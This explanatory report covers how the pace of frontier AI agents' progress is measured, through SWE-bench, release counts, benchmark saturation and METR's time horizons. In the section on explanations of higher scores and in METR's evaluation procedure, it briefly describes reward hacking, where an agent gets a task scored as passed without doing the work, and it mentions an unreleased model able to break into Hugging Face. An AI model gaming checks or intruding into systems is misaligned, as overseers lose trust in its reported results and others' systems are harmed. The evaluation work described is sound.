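# How fast frontier AI models are improving at agentic tasks, and how the pace is measured

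## What does it mean to say that AI agents are improving quickly?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time of its release. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, answer a chemistry question and write a computer program. When such a model works on a task over many steps, using tools like a terminal or a web browser, people in the field call it an agent. Agents have improved fast by most published measures. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer up to about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models,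 had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

"Frontier" also has a different, legal meaning. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A model above that threshold keeps its legal status after newer models overtake it, whereas a definition based on capability would then exclude it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definition needs updating.

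### From instruction to score

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model works from at each step) and runs the loop of steps. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

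*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known benchmarks for coding. It started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 12 popular Python projects. It kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The average problem report is 195 words long. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix touched about 33, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

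OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a later subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. One task comes from a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, who reported that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the report and a copy of the codebase. In a typical run, the model issues a command to search the code for kernS, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then opens the file, runs the user's example to reproduce the crash, edits a few lines and runs the example again. The loop continues until the model ends it or the budget of time or text runs out.

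A program scores each attempt by running two sets of tests that the agent never saw. The first set failed on the old code and must now pass. In this case, it checks that kernS turns the text into the expression 2x/(x−1). The second set passed on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

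The SymPy task is well specified, meaning that it is self-contained and has clear instructions and a success criterion that software can check. Most measurements of agents use such tasks because they are easy to score and the results are hard to dispute. But they are tidier than most jobs, which, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score.

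### Level, rate and acceleration

Talk of "rapid progress" often conflates four quantities. Release cadence is how often new models come out. The level is how capable the best model is on a given date. The rate is how fast that level rises, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. An invented example shows how far these quantities can diverge. Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 on some capability index at the start of year 1, and every release improves on the last.

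| Year | Releases | Gain per release | Best score at year's end | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 112 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 124 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 136 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 160 | 24 |

Between year 1 and year 3, the rate stays at 12 points a year while the cadence rises sixfold. Anyone following the announcements would feel that progress had sped up, while a reader who looked only at the size of each step would think it had slowed down. The rate does not increase until year 4, when the cadence is flat.

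Acceleration is also the hardest of these to measure. A level takes one measurement, a rate takes two and acceleration takes at least three, and their errors combine. If each year-end score in the table had an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error would be about 2.8 points for the rise over a year and about 4.9 points for the change in that rise from one year to the next. An increase in the yearly rise from 12 points to 24 would then be distinguishable from noise, but an increase from 12 to 16 could be noise.

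Real estimates have the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

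### Why the unit matters

The table assumed an index on which a one-point gain means the same at every level, which is not true of benchmark percentages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. A benchmark can tell models apart only between those extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly. Plotted against capability, the score follows an S-curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top.

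It follows that equal steps in the score are unequal steps in capability. Going from 40% to 45% cuts the failures from 60 in every hundred tasks to 55, or by a twelfth. Going from 90% to 95% halves them. If the S-curve has the common logistic form, the score p depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D, with a slope a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so that C − D = (1/a) · ln(p / (1 − p))

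Under this formula, going from 40% to 45% takes a gain in capability of about 0.20/a, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 0.75/a, more than three and a half times as much. This calculation assumes that the last few tasks are hard but fair, and often some are broken. When OpenAI had developers screen a sample of the original SWE-bench, the process removed 68.3% of the sampled tasks, mostly for vague problem statements or for tests that could reject a correct solution. OpenAI thought the filter was too strict. Still, if 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, the highest score a model can reach is 95%.

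A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. For an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, with the first model at 95% and the fifth at 93%, the index is about 0.92, in the highest of the paper's five bands. With the first model at 60% and the fifth at 40%, it is about 0.16. A high index alone does not show that a benchmark is saturated, because the top models can also cluster at a low score. The paper calls this stagnation, and better models may end it.

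By this measure, Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than this count, which depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of tasks in the standard error, while the textbook formula uses the number itself. With the textbook formula, the invented benchmark at 95% and 93% drops from 0.92 to about 0.17. When they tried that formula on the real benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same band, although the ranking barely changed.

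One way out is a unit without a ceiling. METR uses the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate. Such a quantity can double again and again, and for that it needs a different kind of graph. Take an invented horizon of 1 hour that doubles every six months: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 hours. On an ordinary scale the steps are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the curve bends sharply upwards. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so the same series becomes a straight line. In symbols, with a starting horizon H₀ and a doubling time d,

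H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), so that log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

The second expression describes a line with slope 1/d. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore means exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods.

The meaning of "acceleration" depends on whether growth is counted in hours or in doublings. The invented series accelerates all the time when counted in hours. Counted in doublings, it grows at a constant two a year, and it accelerates only if the doubling time shortens and the line bends upwards. Researchers who ask whether AI progress has sped up nearly always mean a shorter doubling time. A straight line may not continue, because growth that will later level off looks exponential in its early part, as METR notes. Although a scale in hours has no maximum, the available tasks limit how far along it models can be measured. Since May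 2026, METR has marked its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set.

### Who needs to know the pace

Safety rules, forecasts and purchasing decisions all depend on how fast AI agents are improving. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, bases one threshold on whether AI has doubled the pace at which aggregate capabilities advance. A clarification in April 2026 ruled out reading this as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the July 2026 version as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause of the change. Under version 3.0 of the policy, reaching the threshold committed the company to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's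 RSP v3.0*. Measurement therefore determines when a commitment applies, and people can disagree about it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed their early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold, while Cotra, going by METR's findings, thought the company had already crossed it. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the rate of improvement is constant or rising. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Buyers have to decide whether each new model is worth the switch. Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. More frequent releases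 mean they face that work more often.

### Three explanations of a higher score

When a new model beats an old one on a benchmark, it is often because the new model is more capable, and the long rise in SWE-bench scores would be hard to explain otherwise. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. On the Verified subset, according to Anthropic, models later went from 40% to over 80% in a single year. But the 1.96% and the over 80% come from different tests. In the 2023 test, a search program picked out files for the model to write its patch from, the model could not explore the code or run anything, and the task set still contained the flawed problems.

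A score can also rise because the test has become more favourable. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. GPT-4o went from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified subset without any change to the model. Scaffolds also change over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own in February 2026, according to a notice in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts at a task has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries, but a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The gains are still real, because a better scaffold gives the user a better agent. But it is a mistake to credit the model with the difference, and running the old model in the new set-up will usually expose that mistake.

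The remaining possibility is that the test no longer measures what it did. The tasks or their solutions may have entered the training data (contamination), or the agent may get a task scored as passed without doing the intended work (reward hacking). SWE-bench is vulnerable to contamination because its problems and their fixes are public on GitHub, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on them. Rerunning an old model does not help with contamination, but new tasks do, because a model cannot have memorised the fix for a problem that arose after its training ended. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that it could keep producing such tasks.

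## How often are frontier models released?

The table lists the main model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from March 2023 to early December 2026. It leaves out image and audio models and most cheaper ones. Google's dates are for releases on its API, the interface that outside programs use to call a model, and some are for experimental or preview versions.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
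|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 1 (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | Gemini Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (21 Jun), second Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 Oct) | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (Sep) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (23 May), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
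| Jan–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Jul–Dec 2026 | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov), 4 Neon (18 Nov) |

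The developers' own pages confirm most of these dates. From August 2025 onwards, the Claude dates on endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software products receive support, match Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) to the day. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the earliest retirement of each active model exactly one year after its launch. For Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, which implies a launch on 9 November 2026. Google (2026) keeps a dated log, whose latest entries appear in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's record is patchier. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover a May update to GPT-5.5 but not the model's launch, which AI News Today (2026), a minor site, dates to 23 April. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) has two entries for the arrival of GPT-6.2 in the API, dated 17 and 18 November. A one-day error affects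 the measured release cadence far less than the rule for what counts as a release.

### Why published counts disagree

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. It treats models from the same family released on the same day as one release. It lists 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to 16 July. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026), an automatically generated report, uses a tracker that covers ten developers and includes variants. It lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in 2026 up to the end of July.

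Both counts show releases becoming much more frequent between 2023 and 2025, but they differ on how much faster releases have become in 2026. If releases continue at the pace of the year's first 197 days, Segreto's count would reach about 43 for the year, 78% more than in 2025, while Keenable's would reach about 94, 12% more.

Anthropic's release rate depends on which launches are counted. The company launched models on six days in 2025 and on twelve days in 2026 up to 5 December, excluding a restricted release in April. By that count its pace doubled, but five of the six extra launches were of cheaper models. Anthropic introduced Opus 5, for instance, as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price. Only five launches in 2025 and six in 2026 gave the public a stronger Claude than any before. Opus 5.5 might count as a seventh for 2026, because Anthropic introduced it as level with Fable 5.1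 on most work, and it beat Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Keenable applied a similar rule to the whole field, counting only models that took the outright lead on an index of benchmarks, and found 27. The average gap between new leaders, taken over the five latest, was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 days at the end of 2025 and 28 days in July 2026. By this measure, new leaders were arriving more slowly in mid-2026 than at the end of 2025, while Segreto's flagships were arriving faster.

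### The pooling effect

The cadence of the field also depends on how many developers are in it. Three developers that each release a model every 120 days produce one release per 40 days on average. If three more join them on the same schedule, the average gap drops to 20 days, although nobody has become faster. When developers differ in pace, their rates add up, so the combined gap is

D = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ)

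where each d is one developer's average gap. With n equally fast developers this reduces to d/n. The formula holds however the dates fall. All six could release on the same day and then nothing for four months, and the average would still come to one release per 20 days.

Segreto describes the fall in the industry-wide gap as largely a composition effect of this kind, but the company figures in the same article suggest that about half of the increase in releases since 2024 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already releasing frontier models that year. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. At yearly rates, the two companies together went from about 7 releases to about 23, while the industry-wide count went from 12 to about 43.

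Confusing the industry's combined release rate with a single developer's matters most when extrapolating. Segreto calculates that if the trends continued, the industry would reach one release a day around 2029 or 2030, but Anthropic alone would take until about 2031 and OpenAI until about 2033. Google would never get there on its 2026 trend, because the gap between its releases had widened. Segreto has little confidence in any of these projections.

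### Which developers have sped up?

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), published on 20 June, examined five developers separately and found two of them accelerating. Anthropic had made 6 major releases in the latest four quarters, roughly triple its earlier yearly rate, and OpenAI had made 5, more than double its own. Google had made 4, with its pace nearly flat through 2025 and then rising sharply in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek had made 2, keeping a steady pace, and Meta had made none since Llama 4 in April 2025. SwiftAlerts says it left out point releases to avoid rewarding inflated version numbers, yet it includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so another analyst applying the same rule could easily have got different totals.

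The gaps between OpenAI's flagship releases in the table have since lengthened, from 28 and 49 days early in 2026 to 77, 56 and 75 days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said in September that the company's release pace had fallen behind its rivals'.

Google released its cheaper Flash models at shrinking intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days, while the gaps between its larger models grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and the next model of that rank, Gemini 4 Argon, came another 236 days later. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had explained in July that the next generation would need "much larger base models" (9to5Google, 2026). Three more Gemini 4 models followed within 36 days of Argon's release.

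### How long does a model stay at the top?

None of these counts shows whether a new model is better than its competitors. For that, researchers can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which it estimates from results on many benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives further figures from the same analysis, which dates from the middle of 2026. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead had changed 17 times, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks. (Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March. The February date probably comes from the version stamp in the model's technical name, 29 February.)

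A company that spends four weeks testing a new leading model before adopting it would, at the median, have three weeks of use before another model passed it. These shorter leads don't show that the field was improving seven times as fast as in 2023. The Decoder points out that GPT-4 was an outlier at its launch, so its long lead partly reflects how far behind the others started. The steps between leaders have also become smaller. Pooling developers affects leads as well as release counts, because when more developers are near the front, each one leads for less time, even if none of them changes pace.

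Narrow leads can also change later, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. Globaïa notes that this can move earlier scores by a few points. The overall rise is far larger, from 122 for GPT-4 to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

### What a release date hides

Developers choose version numbers freely, without having to show a gain in capability. In 2024 Anthropic released two different models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four months apart, and users could distinguish them only by the date in the technical name. Google released four dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in twelve weeks between March and June 2025. In 2026 it released Flash models numbered 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 in less than four months. OpenAI went from 5.6 to 6 in eight weeks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg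 Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", but the name is weak evidence that it was one.

A product can also change without any release. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking in ChatGPT, because users preferred faster answers. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Someone who tested the model in December and again in late January could have got different results under the same model name.

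Several releases may share one pre-trained model. In pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, a developer trains a base model on an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and a developer can repeat this shorter stage without repeating pre-training. Some releases involve even smaller changes. OpenAI states that o3-pro, launched in June 2025, uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical apart from their safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. None of the counts above separates new base models from further work on old ones.

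A developer may use a model for months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces) also covers models "deployed for significant internal use", which need not be public. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, OpenAI had an unreleased research model capable enough to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pichai was already talking about internal progress on Gemini 4 about eleven weeks before Argon came out.

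The usual delay between training and release is hard to estimate. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, four months before its release, according to the launch post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, but an unknown part of those months went into training. There are also rumours about unreleased models. In August, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had finished a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train its successor. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) covered this as an example of fan-like speculation, and it is not evidence that Anthropic had such a model.

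Restrictions on access make release dates even harder to define. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in early April 2026, and some of them used it to find and fix software flaws, but the company did not put it on general sale. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Three days later Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal. Access returned on 1 July. The release of this level of capability could therefore be dated to April, 9 June or 1 July. The first and last of these dates are about twelve weeks apart, which is longer than the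 median model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

Other developers have also staggered or restricted access. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and it limits GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, to approved customers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, which gives approved defenders models for finding and fixing security flaws. Developers may also withdraw models soon after launch. On 1 December, seven weeks after launching Gemini 4 Argon, Google announced that it would retire the model. From 15 December, it will route requests for Argon to Carbon.

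### Do faster releases show that AI is speeding up AI research?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, suggested in June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies that have such AI should ship products and models at a rising rate. He saw this only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts made its charts to test the idea and described a possible mechanism. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI does the same with its agent, Codex. Each model would thus help developers release the next one sooner, although no model changes its own weights.

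The mechanism is plausible, but release dates are poor evidence for it. SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curve. The pattern also did not last. Since June, OpenAI has released flagships at longer intervals, and Google, which was supposed to lack the advantage, has released four Gemini 4 models. Google did not fall behind in quality either. In Anthropic's own results table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2. But OpenAI's longer intervals do not refute Mollick, since a company might take more time over a bigger step.

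Competition better explains the timing of some releases. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025) points out that Google's Gemini 3 arrived less than a week after GPT-5.1. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, the three companies launched models on five different days. With so many releases a year, some will coincide by chance, but a company with a finished model can choose when to launch it. Segreto argues that any developer that slows down soon loses paying customers to the others.

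Cheaper post-training is the other main rival explanation. Developers used to save their improvements for one large annual release. Once they could improve an existing base model and ship the result, they could release the same progress in smaller steps. Segreto calls this a one-time change, and so expects that halving the gap between releases again would require a new cause. If that is right, releases should become much more frequent and then level off. Keenable's count, which grew 12% in 2026, fits this prediction well. Segreto's own count does not fit it yet, and neither count isolates the effect of post-training.

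The explanations differ most in the gain they predict per release. If companies are splitting the same progress into more releases, each release would improve less and the yearly gain would stay the same. The yearly gain would grow if AI is speeding up research, however many releases a company divides it into. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic therefore uses benchmark results and internal data, not release dates.

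## How is agents' progress measured in hours of human work?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind METR's time horizons, following a proposal Richard Ngo made in 2023. People and agents attempt the same tasks, and a curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is its 50% horizon. Task lengths are in working hours, so an 8-hour task is a day's work, a 40-hour task is a week's and a 167-hour task is a month's.

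### The tasks and their human times

The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest were 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, like picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. METR wrote these to also measure models from before 2023, which could do little else. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 more, from a minute to 30 hours long. In one family, which takes people about 9 minutes, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In another, which takes 56 minutes, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files alone. The last seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, and each is rated at eight hours.

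METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks. It would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another problem. Some tasks are close variants of each other. To keep large families of variants from dominating, Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

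To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. They succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks.

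The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Both people are then a factor of two from the typical time, which suits a method that counts progress in doublings. For 21 HCAST tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the time themselves. RE-Bench tasks have a fixed time, so an agent passes by matching the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

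How human times are treated affects the time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several treatments and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

### Running the agent

METR first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks. It uses this set to choose a scaffold, which may be a general-purpose one like ReAct or Triframe or a developer's own coding tool like Claude Code or Codex, and to fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. METR then measures the model on a separate, larger test set, because if it tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, some of the model's success would reflect the tuning.

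The agent makes six independent runs at each task in the test set (eight in the 2025 paper), and each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. That makes about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

METR then looks for reward hacking. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any score. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough budget. It counts each run as a success or a failure, and if a task gives a continuous score, it sets a threshold that represents human performance.

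This work limits how many models METR can cover. After its 8 May 2026 update, METR's page listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. METR warns readers not to treat its published estimates as a complete record of the most capable models.

### From success rates to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success p from the human time t:

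p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the S-curve that related benchmark scores to capability earlier, with log₂ h as the capability, log₂ t as the difficulty and β as the slope. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β), so a larger β means success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

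Psychologists score tests using a similar curve, from item response theory. They normally estimate each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead base a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so the result is in units of time, which people can understand.

The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same two numbers. For 80%, the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Setting the expression inside σ equal to that gives

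β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = 1.386, so that t = h · 2^(−1.386/β)

METR's corrected estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 720/70, or about 10.3, which is 3.36 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.36 gives a β of about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. With h and β known, the curve gives a prediction for any length of task:

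| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete one in three tasks that take a person a week, but would fail about one in fourteen that take ten minutes. The raw results for long tasks look similar. Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take people more than 8 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

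In 2025, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested a factor of four as a rule of thumb. Its title refers to a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work a task requires. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. That would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, more than three times METR's figure. Opus 4.6 therefore fails short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute would predict, and something other than length must explain many of those failures.

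The same formula, with β at 0.41, puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 19 seconds. METR does not report a horizon at 99% because measuring it would take a great many very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and because broken tasks would affect the result far more. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

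METR also estimates the uncertainty in each horizon with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new set of task families at random from the real one, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task. It then refits the curve, and repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The range that contains 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The errors tend to affect all models in the same direction, because a task set that happens to be easy for its length raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

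### From horizons to a doubling time

Two models' horizons and release dates are enough to estimate a rough pace. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a horizon of about 719 minutes, or about 180 times as long. Since log₂ 180 is about 7.5, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times in the 1,059 days between the releases, or about once every 141 days.

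This estimate depends only on its two endpoints. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would give doubling times of 168 and 106 days respectively. Uncertainty about GPT-4's horizon adds to this, although a small change has little effect. For example, starting from 3.5 minutes instead of 4 gives a doubling time of 138 days.

METR's own method fits a straight line to the logarithm of all the frontier models' horizons against their release dates, so that no single model determines the slope. For models from 2023 through Opus 4.5, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. The two-point figure of 141 days is inside that interval, and the difference is too small to be meaningful.

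### How the estimates have changed

The 2025 paper covered six years of models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. But o3 was above the fitted trend line, and Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up since 2024.

They also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is uneven because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

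The paper calculated that if the seven-month trend continued, a model with a horizon of one month would arrive around mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which was based on only seven frontier models, would bring that forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

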